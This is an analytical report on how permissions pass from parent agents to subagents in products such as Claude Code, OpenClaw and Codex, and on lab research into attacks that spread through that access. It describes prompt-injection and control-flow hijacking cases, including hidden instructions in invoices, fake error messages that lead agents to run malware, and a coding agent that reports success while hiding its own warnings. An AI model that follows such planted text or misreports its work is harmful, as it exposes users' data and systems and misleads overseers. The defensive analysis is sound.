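Rules in everyday language also need software that matches each tool to a category. Yan tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 tools that it had not encountered before. Its full set of action labels matched people's labels for 69 of them, and its main label was acceptable for 90. The set was deliberately difficult, but such mistakes matter because a rule against deletion won't block a tool if the software doesn't recognise that the tool deletes things. The software bases its labels on the tool's name and description, which a hostile developer can write. The main experiment used labels that Yan had checked, so labelling mistakes did not affect its results.

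A company can also have a model approve actions instead of a person. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this for Claude Code after finding how often users approved actions. The model missed 17%, or about nine, of a selected set of 52 actions that went further than they should have. Using a model reduces interruptions, but the model, like a person, has difficulty determining what the task needs.

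### Over-granting and refusals

Making a given decider stricter usually makes it refuse more permissions that tasks need. Raising RoBERTa's thresholds from the loosest setting to the strictest reduced the weighted over-grant from 0.97 to 0.42 per task, but increased the share of tasks missing a permission from 16% to 27%. The right setting depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

But some changes reduced one error without increasing the other. Noyan's fixed list for external email improved precision and reduced refusals. Training with procedures increased workspace precision and completion. Checking a broad list entry by entry helped the strict models in AuthBench finish more sensitive tasks and reduced successful attacks. In each case, the decider received better information or an easier question. This suggests that many over-grants happen because the decider doesn't know what the task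 needs, and that simply making it stricter is a poor remedy.

The consequences of a refusal also depend on the agent. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model. An agent may find another legitimate way to finish, report what is missing, or keep repeating the forbidden call. A developer who changes the model may therefore need to reconsider which permissions to grant, even if the task is the same.

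In the invoice check, ordinary code can handle the hardest part of the decision without a model. If the company records which files are March invoices when they arrive, the code can list the 40 paths before any agent starts. The user's request sets the maximum access, and the assistant can choose which subagent gets the list. The finance lead then only has to review exceptions, such as a credit note that isn't on the list.

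## What a subagent inherits from its parent

Even if someone chooses the extractor's tools and files carefully, the harness may also pass on things that nobody chose. Seven kinds of access can pass from parent to child when an agent creates another:

| What can pass | In the invoice check |
|---|---|
| Tools | The assistant's `mail_send` |
| Permission rules | A rule that allows reading anywhere in the folder |
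| Approval mode | The user's decision to accept all file edits without a prompt |
| Files | A working folder with 600 documents in it |
| Credentials | The login that the assistant uses for the ledger |
| Conversation and memory | Something the user mentioned earlier about a colleague's pay |
| The right to create agents | The ability to start another subagent, with access of its own |

Products handle these separately, so the extractor could have a single tool and still receive the assistant's whole conversation.

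### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that delegated access may shrink but never grow as it passes down. Together with the role ceiling and the task's need, it gives a limit for any new subagent:

child's grant ⊆ parent's grant ∩ role ceiling ∩ task need

The child may hold an item of access only if its parent holds it, the role permits it and the task requires it. Suppose the company's ceiling for invoice checks permits `file_read`, `ledger_read`, `mail_read` and `mail_send`, while the assistant has all eight tools. Four possible grants then come out as follows:

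| Proposed grant | Parent holds it | Role permits it | Task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant gives the extractor `file_read` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Assistant gives the extractor `mail_read` | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Assistant gives a subagent that corrects entries `ledger_write` | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Extractor gives its own "notifier" `mail_send` | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

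The fourth grant shows why a role ceiling isn't enough. The user asked for an email, so the ceiling has to include `mail_send`. If the extractor can create agents and the harness checks each new agent only against the ceiling, the extractor can describe a "notifier", give it `mail_send` and tell it what to write. Checking what the new agent needs doesn't prevent this either, since a notifier does need to send email. The harness blocks the notifier only if it also compares the notifier's grant with the extractor's, which doesn't include `mail_send`.

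Each subagent's grant is a subset of its parent's, so no descendant of an agent that lacks `mail_send` can have it. Checking that a grant is a subset requires comparing the allowed arguments as well as the tool names. If the extractor can read only 40 files but gives a child `file_read` with no path restriction, the child can read 600 files even though their tool lists match.

A drawback of attenuation is that the orchestrator must hold every permission its subagents need, because it can pass on only what it holds. The assistant would need `file_read`, `ledger_read` and `mail_send` even if it never used them itself, and it also reads every subagent's report.

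### What products pass on by default

Current products vary in how much a subagent receives from its parent, and most let it have something its parent lacks. The main sources for the table below are Anthropic's Claude Code documentation (November 2026), OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* (October), OpenCode's *Agents* (November), OpenAI's *Subagents* (June) and LangChain's *Subagents* (November). OpenClaw is open-source software for running agents that people can reach through chat services, and Deep Agents is LangChain's library for building agents. The details for Hermes, a coding agent from Nous Research, come from Barbaste and colleagues' study of its July 2026 code.

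| System | If the definition sets no tools or permissions | Can a child have tools its parent lacks? | Conversation it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most of the parent's tools | Yes, from MCP servers in its definition | None, except in a fork |
| OpenClaw | What the general tool policy allows, minus a fixed list | With the operator's permission | None by default |
| OpenCode | Nearly everything | Yes | None |
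| Codex | The parent's sandbox and MCP servers | Yes, from MCP servers in its definition | All, the last few turns, or none |
| Deep Agents | The parent's tools | Yes, from its own tool list | None, except in a fork |
| Hermes | The parent's tools, minus six | No | None |

Of the six, only Hermes implements attenuation for tools as a plain intersection. According to Barbaste and colleagues, its code gives a child only tools that the parent also has, then removes those for delegating further, questioning the user, writing to memory and scheduling work.

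OpenClaw first applies to a subagent the ordinary tool policy of its parent, or of the agent that the parent is calling. It then adds restrictions specific to subagents, in which a `deny` entry always overrides an `allow` entry. Subagents lose tools for managing the system, scheduling jobs and messaging other sessions, and no ordinary `allow` entry can restore them. An operator can add a final list of allowed tools, but it can only narrow what remains.

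OpenClaw has widened its exception for subagents that it shows to the user as separate sessions. In October 2026, it still applied the fixed list to them. By late November, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, these sessions no longer had the built-in restrictions, because the user can type in them as in any other session. They still inherit restrictions from the sandbox, the chat channel and the sender.

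OpenCode has moved away from attenuation. In the July code, Barbaste and colleagues found that a child inherited its parent's `deny` rules and its rules about folders outside the project. The child therefore couldn't do anything that a rule forbade its parent to do, but it might be able to act without asking where its parent had to ask. In the newer version, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*, a custom subagent uses "its own permissions, not a subset of its parent’s permissions". Those permissions start from a base policy that allows every action, with prompts only for reading certain files that often hold passwords.

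In OpenCode, a parent's rules control which agents it may launch. But the built-in Plan agent, which can't edit ordinary project files, has no documented rule against launching the General subagent, which can edit them. A developer who wants to stop Plan from changing files through General would have to deny it permission to launch General. A `deny` rule for all agents might not help, since the last matching rule wins and an agent's own rules come last. OpenCode also has a separate kind of rule, called a policy, that can only deny permissions and applies after all the others, so it can serve as a permission ceiling.

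Deep Agents passes on the parent's tools by default, but a tool list in the child's definition replaces them. In one of LangChain's examples, a research subagent has a web search tool and the main agent has none. File permissions work the same way. If a developer writes one rule about the March invoices for the extractor, the extractor loses any inherited rule about the payroll folder and may be able to read files that its parent can't.

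An ordinary Deep Agents child doesn't inherit its parent's custom middleware, so an argument check placed there covers only the parent. However, LangChain does by default pass every subagent the runtime context, a set of values that the application supplies when it starts the parent. A ledger password stored in that context would be available to the tools of all three subagents in the invoice check, although only the matcher needs the ledger. LangChain describes the library's approach as "trust the LLM" and advises developers to enforce boundaries in the tools or the sandbox.

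Under that approach, LangChain says, an agent can do anything its tools allow, so a developer who writes a new tool list for a subagent is setting the main limit on what the subagent can do.

### Approval modes

A subagent's approval mode determines which of its tool calls need a person's approval. In Claude Code, if the user has set the main conversation to accept edits automatically, let a classifier decide or skip approvals, every subagent runs in that mode, regardless of its own definition. A developer might define a subagent that asks before each edit and confirm in an ordinary session that it does, but it will stop asking if a user later turns on automatic edits for unrelated work.

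Codex has a similar rule. A custom agent's file can make the agent read-only, but when Codex creates a child, it reapplies the choices the user made during the session. According to OpenAI, it does this even if the child's file has different settings, and the choices include `--yolo`, which turns off both approvals and the sandbox.

Both rules satisfy attenuation, because neither gives the child more access than its parent has. But both discard a restriction written for the task, which the intersection would keep. A harness could avoid this by always using the stricter of the two modes.

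A subagent can also have a looser permission mode than its parent. When the main conversation is in Claude Code's manual mode, the subagent uses the mode in its own definition, so it may be able to edit files without asking even though its parent has to ask. Anthropic no longer lets a definition make a subagent skip approvals altogether when its parent asks for them.

Approvals can also pass from a subagent to its parent. In Claude Code, approving a subagent's request for the whole session also approves it for the main conversation. OpenCode saves an "always" answer for the whole project, although the answer can't override a `deny` rule. Attenuation only limits the access a parent passes to its child, so it doesn't stop an approval given to one subagent from applying to other agents. Users can prevent this by approving only a single call.

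In Claude Code, a message from another agent, including the parent, doesn't count as the user's answer to a permission request and can't change a subagent's permission settings.

### Forks and inherited conversation

A Claude Code fork inherits its parent's whole conversation. It also gets all its parent's tools, because it skips the filters that apply to other subagents. If the assistant forked itself to read the invoices, the fork that read the hostile invoice would have all eight tools.

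A fork inherits what its parent has already read, even if the harness removes some of its tools. Suppose the assistant looked up salaries before it started on the invoices. A fork with only `file_read` would still have the salaries in its context and could copy them into its report. Inheriting the conversation therefore gives the fork access to data, and a harness can limit that access only by leaving out part of the conversation.

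Barbaste and colleagues found that, in Codex's July code, a subagent could receive either the parent's full history or only the last few turns. In both cases, Codex removed the parent's tool calls and reasoning but kept the instructions, the user's messages and the parent's final answers. This would remove most of what the assistant read in the payroll file, but the subagent would still see a salary that the assistant had quoted in a final answer.

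Forks are popular partly because they are cheap. Model providers often charge less for a request that begins with the same text as an earlier one, since they can reuse the stored processing. A fork qualifies for this discount because it begins with its parent's prompt and tool descriptions. LangChain warns that changing the tools shortens the text the two requests share. A developer who gives a fork fewer tools may therefore pay more for it.

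A harness can avoid that trade-off by leaving the tool descriptions in place and blocking forbidden calls. OpenClaw does this when subagents finish and their results restart the agent that requested them. The restarted agent sees its usual tool descriptions, but calling a forbidden tool only returns a message that it isn't available, so the model may waste a call.

Claude Code now enables forking by default, so Claude can start a fork without the user asking. Anthropic says a developer can prevent this with a `deny` rule for `Agent(fork)`. An ordinary subagent doesn't receive the main conversation's automatic memory, but a hostile line in the project's instruction files could still reach the subagent.

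### When the harness compares the grants

A child's grant can start as a subset of its parent's and later exceed it. Suppose the assistant creates the matcher, and an administrator then withdraws the assistant's access to the ledger. If the matcher has its own copy of the grant, it can still read the ledger.

Fixing a subagent's grant at creation prevents its access from growing unnoticed. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, from May 2026, explains that the software records each subagent's role when it starts, so that a restored session can't regain an orchestrator's powers. A resumed Claude Code subagent likewise keeps the tool set from its first run. But the same record preserves access that should have been revoked. The enforcement point can handle both problems by treating the recorded grant as a maximum and checking the current rules before each call. OpenClaw does this for some handoffs between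 agents. Credentials raise the same problem outside the harness, and some tokens partly address it by letting holders reduce the token's access but not expand it.

### Children with tools their parents lack

In Claude Code, a subagent's definition can name an MCP server that isn't available in the main conversation. The harness connects to the server when the subagent starts and disconnects when it finishes. Anthropic presents this mainly as a way to keep tool descriptions out of the parent's context, but it also lets a subagent have access that its parent lacks. For example, the notifier could have its own mail server while the assistant had no mail tool.

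OpenClaw has a more deliberate exception, the `delegateToolsTo` setting. In OpenClaw's example, an agent named `intake` receives requests but can't run commands or change files. Another agent, `coder`, can do both. A child of `intake` would normally inherit those restrictions. If the operator lists `coder` under `delegateToolsTo`, `intake` can hand work to `coder`, and `coder` keeps its tools.

The exception is narrow:

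- The operator has to name the exact target, and must separately permit `intake` to call it. `intake` can't request the exception when it creates a child.
- It lifts only the restrictions in `intake`'s own `deny` list. Those from the sandbox, the sender, the conversation and the global settings remain, as do the fixed restrictions on subagents.
- `coder` can start helpers of its own kind with the same access, but it can't pass the exception to a third agent.
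- When `coder` reports back, `intake` has the same tools as before.
- If the operator withdraws the exception, OpenClaw refuses any later action that depended on it. It doesn't undo what has already started.

On a strict reading, this breaks attenuation, because the child can run commands and its parent can't. The operator presumably restricted `intake` because strangers can write to it, and a stranger's request can now lead to an agent with a command line.

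The reply is that the parent isn't the source of `coder`'s access. The operator is. The operator gave `coder` its tools and gave `intake` something smaller, the right to start `coder`. Each grant is a subset of what the operator holds, so nothing has grown. The rule can take account of this by naming whoever sets the grant:

child's grant ⊆ source's grant ∩ role ceiling ∩ task need

If the parent chooses the child's tools as it works, the parent is the source and the original rule applies. So the extractor still can't create a notifier with `mail_send`, although an operator can configure one in advance.

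This reply holds only if the parent can't change the operator's settings. Claude Code ignores MCP servers in definitions from plugins, and it loads those in a project's definitions only after the user has trusted the folder. It doesn't make that check for definitions in the user's personal folder. Claude can write definition files, so an agent with permission to write there might add a server and then start a subagent that uses it. The server would then come from the parent, even though the definition is in the user's folder. The operator can prevent this by denying agents write access to their own configuration.

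The reply is also about permission, but `intake` gains authority. It can't run a command, but it writes the task for an agent that can. OpenClaw's conditions limit which agent receives the task and what tools that agent has, but they don't ensure that the task is reasonable. An operator who turns on `delegateToolsTo` should assume that anyone who can write to `intake` has some influence over `coder`, and should therefore restrict `coder`, for example to a sandbox with one repository.

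Even so, the exception can make a system safer than strict attenuation would. If a subagent could never have tools its parent lacks, the operator would have to give `intake` the command line or drop the handoff. The invoice check is likewise safer when the assistant has no mail tool and the operator limits the notifier to the finance lead's address than when the assistant must hold `mail_send` to pass it on.

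### The right to create agents

A harness can permit or refuse the creation of agents. What an agent can do with that permission depends on the inheritance rules. In OpenCode, a child uses its own permissions, so an agent that can launch any other can indirectly do whatever the most powerful of them can do. Under strict attenuation, a child adds capacity but no new tools. An extractor limited to 60 turns could start 20 children with 60 turns each, adding 1,200 turns in total.

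The simplest limit is to stop a subagent from creating others at all, which a developer can do in Claude Code by leaving `Agent` out of its tool list. A developer can also list the types of child an agent may create, but Claude Code applies that list only to an agent running as the main conversation, so it can't restrict the extractor to one particular helper. A `deny` rule can block a type of subagent, but it applies to the whole session, so it would also stop the assistant from creating that type.

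A depth limit removes the right below a certain layer. It has a large effect on how many agents one request can produce. If every agent creates b children and the limit is d layers, the total is

b + b² + … + bᵈ

With five children each, a limit of one layer allows 5 subagents, three layers allow 155 and five layers allow 3,905. The published defaults vary widely:

| System | Layers below the main agent | Running at once |
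|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 |
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 6 |
| OpenClaw, May 2026 | 1 | 8, and 5 per parent |
| Hermes, July 2026 | 1 | 3 |

By October, OpenClaw had raised its default nesting depth from one to five. An operator who relied on the old default without setting it in the configuration would have allowed four more layers of subagents after an update. OpenAI advises keeping Codex's limit at one, because with deeper nesting, a broad instruction to delegate can cause agents to repeatedly create more agents.

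A limit on how many agents run at once controls the rate at which new subagents start, since each one that finishes makes room for another. The limit may also have exceptions. In Claude Code, a resumed subagent counts toward the limit, but Claude Code doesn't check the limit before resuming it. Agents belonging to some other features have their own limits.

In Anthropic's kit for developers who build on Claude Code, a spending limit on a query covers the whole tree of subagents, because every subagent's requests count towards the query's cost. In the kit's example, the developer turns nesting off, allows five subagents at a time and sets the query to stop when its estimated cost reaches $5. The final cost can be slightly higher, because the query stops only after reaching the limit.

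Claude Opus 5 creates subagents more readily than earlier models, and in some configurations Claude Code adds an instruction not to delegate unless asked. Anthropic recommends setting the numerical limits as well.

The invoice check needs only one layer of subagents. The assistant needs the right to create three subagents, one after another, and none of the three needs the right to create more. These limits keep a mistake from multiplying, but they would still allow a single notifier with an unrestricted `mail_send`.

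## How an attack spreads through inherited access

The hidden instructions in the fortieth invoice can do harm only if an agent follows them and has the access to carry them out. The access a subagent inherits therefore largely determines how far the attack spreads. Four research groups have attacked multi-agent systems in the lab to find out which boundaries fail. None measured how often attackers succeed against systems in everyday use.

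### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own legitimate access for someone who lacks that access. Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two phone apps. An app without permission to read the phone's location gets the location through the system settings app, which does have permission.

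An attack on an agent has the same parts:

| Part | Phone apps | Invoice check |
|---|---|---|
| Requester without access | The app that can't read the location | The outsider who wrote the invoice |
| Route for the request | A message between apps | Text in the invoice, then perhaps a subagent's report |
| Deputy | The settings app | An agent that follows the text and holds a suitable tool |
| Access misused | Reading the location | `ledger_read` or `mail_send`, for example |

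An extractor that inherits all eight tools can act as the deputy on its own. If the extractor has only `file_read`, the outsider needs it to pass the request to an agent with more useful tools, such as the assistant.

The subtitle of Hardy's paper, "or why capabilities might have been invented", points to a remedy. A capability here is a reference to an object that also carries the right to use it, like the two open files that the shell gives to `cat`. The outsider has no capability for the ledger, so a deputy that used only capabilities supplied by its requester couldn't open the ledger for the outsider. But an agent usually receives a file path or an email address as text and uses its own access to act on it, as `cp` does.

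Surapani and colleagues distinguish two graphs. The delegation graph records who gave authority to whom, and the provenance graph records where each piece of content came from and where it can go. Attenuation limits only delegation, so the invoice's text can still travel up to the assistant in the extractor's report, then down to another subagent in a task message, without anyone granting new access. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that the enforcement point should consult both graphs before each call, to check that the agent has the authority to make it and that the content behind the call is allowed to trigger it.

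### A model of roles and inherited memory

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, assume that an attacker has already compromised one agent, and study how the damage spreads to others. They model a multi-agent system as a tree, with the main agent at the root and one parent for each subagent. Each subagent has a role, and each role has a set of resources (tools, skills and outside services) it may use. Agents also have separate rights to create children, stop them or talk to the user.

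A new subagent can start with all of its parent's memory, including the conversation and stored notes, a selected part of it, or none. The model also has two types of subagent: session-based ones, which hold a continuing conversation, and task-oriented ones such as the extractor, which do a job and report back.

Three rules, which Cai and colleagues call invariants, should hold throughout:

- **Termination.** An agent may stop another only if it has the right to stop agents and is either the other's parent or the main agent.
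- **Memory.** If m(a) is the parent's memory and m(b) the child's, then m(b) ⊆ m(a) for full inheritance, m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) for partial inheritance, and m(b) = ∅ for none. Here σ(a, b) is the part that the parent selected.
- **Resources.** access(b) ⊆ resources(role of b).

The resource rule limits a child by its role but doesn't compare it with its parent, so on its own it would let the extractor create a notifier with `mail_send`.

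The memory rule permits a new agent to inherit a complete copy of its parent's memory. If every new agent does so, hostile text that enters the main agent's memory reaches every descendant, which Cai and colleagues describe as a worst case. A task-oriented subagent receives the hostile text only if its starting prompt includes it, so a short task message gives some protection.

### Four weaknesses in OpenClaw

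Cai and colleagues tested these rules mainly on OpenClaw and found four weaknesses:

| Weakness | Rule broken | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted memory inheritance | Memory | A subagent followed a rule that only its parent had received |
| No access control by role | Resources | A subagent ran a disguised program |
| Memory that becomes outdated | Memory, over time | The main agent recorded a file as safe although a subagent had overwritten it |
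| Unauthorized termination | Termination | One subagent stopped another |

For the memory test, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a particular word came up. They then created a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they used the word in a message to the subagent, it read out the file too. The main agent's rule had reached the subagent, but the test doesn't show how. OpenClaw gave new subagents both the main agent's conversation and shared instruction files, and the rule could have come from either.

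In the access test, a subagent created for an unrelated purpose ran a program disguised as an audio file and set it to start whenever the user logged in. OpenClaw did not block any calls or request approval.

In the test of outdated memory, a subagent changed a shared file after the main agent had read it. The main agent wasn't told about the change and relied on what it had read earlier. Any two programs that share a file can have this problem. Cai and colleagues also describe a more serious version, in which someone removes a hostile instruction from the parent's memory but a running child keeps its copy. Their test didn't cover this.

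In the termination test, a subagent that reported the price of Bitcoin stopped another that was tracking the price. An attacker could use the same weakness to stop a subagent that performs safety checks. Cai and colleagues attribute the termination to the subagent's reasoning, not to a particular tool call. But a model's output can't stop another agent unless the harness acts on it, so some tool or command was presumably involved. A check on that tool or command could have blocked the termination.

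The tests show that the version of OpenClaw the researchers used had these weaknesses, but not how often an attack would work, since Cai and colleagues give neither the number of attempts nor a success rate. The paper describes the OpenClaw installation as "stock", but the researchers had switched on command-line access, which the disguised program needed. OpenClaw's documented policy has also changed. By October 2026, subagents received none of the parent's conversation by default, and the parent's tool restrictions applied to them.

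The researchers repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. All five were susceptible, and Cai and colleagues conclude that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a model would count as susceptible whether it followed a hostile instruction once in a hundred attempts or every time.

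Cai and colleagues also examined Hermes and another open-source system, Agent Zero. Both have only task-oriented subagents, so the termination attack from one continuing session doesn't apply. Their subagents also start from a prompt written for the role instead of a copy of the parent's memory. However, changes to the parent's memory don't reach a running child, and neither system restricts tools by role. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes does limit a child to tools its parent has, but this helps little if the parent has a shell. Hermes also asks the user before running certain critical commands, which makes the access attack harder. Cai and colleagues think both systems are safer mainly because they have fewer features, so a later version could lose the advantage by adding some.

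### Defences argued but not tested

Cai and colleagues propose a defence for each weakness. An agent capability registry would record each subagent's resources and rights when its parent creates it. The harness would check every later call against the record and refuse any the record doesn't cover. A parent couldn't register access that it lacks, which adds the comparison missing from the resource rule. The registry could also limit the right to stop an agent to that agent's parent, so the Bitcoin reporter couldn't stop its sibling.

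Nobody could change the record after registration. This would stop a hostile instruction from expanding a subagent's access, but it would also block legitimate expansions, such as access to a credit note that an invoice mentions. The subagent would also keep any access that an administrator had since withdrawn, unless the harness checked the current rules too.

A second mechanism would filter inherited memory. Each part of the parent's memory would have a sensitivity label, such as "public", "task-local" or "privileged", and a child would receive only the parts its role may see. The researchers leave accurate labelling to future work. Even perfect labels would protect secrets better than they would stop attacks, because the text of a hostile web page is public and the filter could pass it to every subagent. Blocking that text would require a label for how trustworthy it is.

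Cai and colleagues propose handling outdated memory with a revision log that nobody can erase. The harness would add an entry when a parent withdraws something or a shared file changes, and a subagent would check the log before relying on what it remembers. The formal definition of this check covers only withdrawals, although their explanation of the shared-file example requires it to detect updates too. The log also can't help until someone has identified the hostile text. If the model performs the check, it may ignore the result, so the researchers suggest a stronger version in which the harness blocks any action based on outdated information.

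The paper reports no tests of these defences. It explains how each would have blocked the corresponding attack and states without proof that the registry keeps subagents within their recorded access. That guarantee holds only if the harness intercepts every call and is useful only if the access recorded for each role is correct, and both conditions are hard to meet.

### False reports from a subagent

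An attack can also spread without inherited access, because orchestrators act on what subagents report. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes tests in which multi-agent systems were asked to read files and web pages containing hostile content disguised as an error message. The subagent that read the content reported the error as a problem it had run into itself, so the system tried something else, such as running a hostile program.

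Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking, because the false report changes which agent acts next. They tested three open-source frameworks, CrewAI, MetaGPT and AutoGen, and ran AutoGen with three kinds of orchestration. The table shows how often a hostile web page led each system to run the attacker's program. Each figure covers two wordings of the user's request and three styles of error message, with ten attempts at each combination.

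| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper reports averages of 45% to 64% for the five systems, somewhat lower than most of the averages calculated from these rows. The differences between models also weaken the claim that changing the model has no effect. In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded in 90% of attempts with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

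Calling the agents in a fixed order didn't prevent the attack, probably because the agent that runs code still gets a turn and can see some of what the other agents have written.

The models' refusals gave little protection. When the researchers directly asked GPT-4o to run the same kind of malicious program, it refused in 72% of cases and never ran it. But in some hijacked systems, one agent refused and the others found another way to complete the attack. In several runs with CrewAI, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator without passing them on. The orchestrator then told the coding agent to run the program.

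Triedman and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection because three known injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. The attack still fits the broad definition of prompt injection, since an agent wrongly follows instructions in material it reads. A system can therefore resist familiar injection templates and still follow hostile instructions written as an error report.

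In one accident relevant to the extractor, the researchers asked an AutoGen system to describe a harmless file in a folder that also contained malicious ones. After describing it, the system explored the folder, found a malicious file and ran it. Limiting which files the agents could open would have prevented this.

These experiments used models that were already old by 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems. Newer models may resist attacks better, as Claude Sonnet 4 did compared with GPT-4o in Shi and colleagues' tests without defences. The attacks with GPT-5.2-Codex and four other newer models in Cai and colleagues' study suggest that the problem has persisted, but don't provide comparable success rates.

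### Agents that obey other agents

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model treats a request from another agent differently from the same request in a document. They gave 18 models from mid-2025 an instruction to install a malicious program and delivered it in three ways:

| Source of the instruction | Models that ran the program at least once |
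|---|---|
| The user's message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A document that the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

In the third arrangement, an agent without command-line access read the hostile document and passed its instruction to another agent that had it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 had all resisted the document, but they ran the program when the request came from another agent. The agents answered the user's question correctly, so the user saw no sign of the attack.

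Each percentage is the share of models that Lupinacci and colleagues found vulnerable. They tried six prompts with up to three runs of each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. But they report a 100% success rate for the most effective prompt in the agent-to-agent test, so repeated attempts don't fully explain the result.

Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the difference to trust between agents, but two features of the experiment could also explain it. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so it may have obeyed because of its role rather than because the request came from an agent. It also received the command without the suspicious wording that surrounded it in the document. A real subagent often works under the same conditions. It receives a task message from its parent and can't see what the parent read before writing it.

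The researchers then gave three of the models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, much narrower tools. One tool was meant only to test a network connection, but it passed its input unchecked to the command line. The attack still worked when it came through a user's message or a document. When it came through another agent, it failed with all three models, because the second agent took the network address from the request and ignored the rest. The researchers then replaced the tool with one for finding files, which had options that could start other programs. With this tool, the attack through another agent worked again with all three models.

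A tool with a narrow purpose therefore helped only when it could do little else in practice. Reviewers of a subagent's tool list need to know what each tool can do with every input it accepts, because its name and usual purpose don't show this.

### Rules about where information came from

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation by comparing an agent's actions with the user's request. Let T be the smallest set of actions needed to carry out the request, including tool calls and messages between agents, with their arguments. An agent escalates its privilege when it takes an action t such that

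t ∉ T

Under this definition, an agent can escalate while using only permitted tools. But a system usually can't determine T in advance, for the same reasons it can't determine exactly what access a task needs.

Their defence, SEAgent, uses labels and information flow instead. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system enforces a central set of rules that the agents can't change. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools, databases and agents have passed information to one another. Before a tool runs, it compares the path leading to the call with its rules. One of them is, in effect:

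```
unverified agent → anything → tool above low sensitivity: deny
```

The middle part of a rule can match any number of agents, so a hostile agent can't avoid the rule by asking a trusted one to act. Tools have labels for what kind of thing they affect, whether they read, write or execute, how sensitive the operation is, and whether their output is trusted or personal. Agents and databases have labels too. A rule can block a call, allow it or refer it to the user.

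Ji and colleagues demonstrated the need for such rules in a simulated smart home. A user installed a search agent whose hidden prompt told it to ask another agent to unlock the front door. The search agent couldn't operate the lock, but the agent that controlled it obeyed. The researchers reproduced the failure in other multi-agent systems and with a benign search agent that had read hostile text. SEAgent blocked the original attack because the unverified search agent was on the path to a highly sensitive tool.

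They also found gaps in two existing defences. IsolateGPT keeps tools in separate compartments under a central planner, but it creates an extra helper for steps between tools and doesn't check that helper's permissions properly. Text from a hostile document reached the helper, which then opened the door. CaMeL fixes the sequence of tool calls before reading any outside text. When the owner asked it to give a relative access using an identity number from a message, hostile text in the message substituted the attacker's number, so the attacker got access even though the sequence of calls was correct.

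On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.1% of cases with no defence, 0.8% with IsolateGPT and 0% with SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in an extended version of the InjecAgent benchmark. People corrected the labels a model had proposed, so these results show how well SEAgent works when the labels are right. The researchers wrote rules for the types of attack they tested, and SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so an attack that follows an unexpected path would get through. Progent, by contrast, blocks every call that no rule allows.

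In a test of ordinary single-agent tasks, SEAgent wrongly stopped only two. In both, the agent tried to record health data or register an appointment after looking something up on Wikipedia, which was labelled untrusted. In a separate comparison that included SEAgent's memory component, the agent's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 50.0% on tasks needing two tools. It rose from 75.8% to 77.8% on tasks needing one tool, and from 66.7% to 77.8% on those needing three or more.

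There is less evidence for systems with several agents. Ji and colleagues used case studies to examine confused deputy attacks because they had no large benchmark. They also measured performance on multi-agent travel and mortgage tasks, where SEAgent raised the overall success rate by up to 10.7 percentage points. But they didn't label the tools or enforce any rules in that test, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work the rules would block.

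The invoice check would probably run into the same difficulty as the Wikipedia tasks. If the company labels invoices as untrusted outside material and `mail_send` as moderately sensitive, SEAgent's rule against prompt injection would block the email to the outsider but also the one to the finance lead, since both follow a path that starts with an invoice. If the company labels the invoices as trusted local files, this rule would block neither email. SEAgent can check arguments too, so the company could add an exception for the finance lead's address. The company could also have SEAgent ask the user, but one of the available answers permanently allows the same pattern.

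### Tracing the hostile invoice twice

Suppose first that the developer leaves the extractor's tool list blank, so the extractor inherits all eight tools. When it reads the fortieth invoice, its model mistakes the hidden text for an instruction. The extractor then opens the payroll file, reads the ledger and emails both to the outsider. The harness permits each of these tools, so the enforcement point allows every call, and the attack succeeds after a single mistake by one model.

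The extractor could still return a correct table of invoices, so the finance lead would see no sign of the attack. It could also use `file_write` or `shell` to put the outsider's instructions in a file that later subagents read when they start. Next month's extractor might then follow those instructions without reading another hostile invoice.

Suppose the same model makes the same mistake, but the extractor has only `file_read`, so it has no tool for reading the ledger, sending email or changing a file. The harness also checks each path against the list of 40 invoices. When the extractor tries to open the payroll file, the harness refuses and records the attempt. An investigator would have good reason to look at the invoice the extractor was processing, because checking invoices doesn't require payroll data.

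The extractor can still put text in its report. If that text includes a false error message, the assistant may look for another way to open the invoice, as the hijacked orchestrators did. An assistant that still has `shell` and `mail_send` could then become the deputy. Restricting the extractor stops the direct attack, but the outsider can still reach `shell` and `mail_send` through the assistant.

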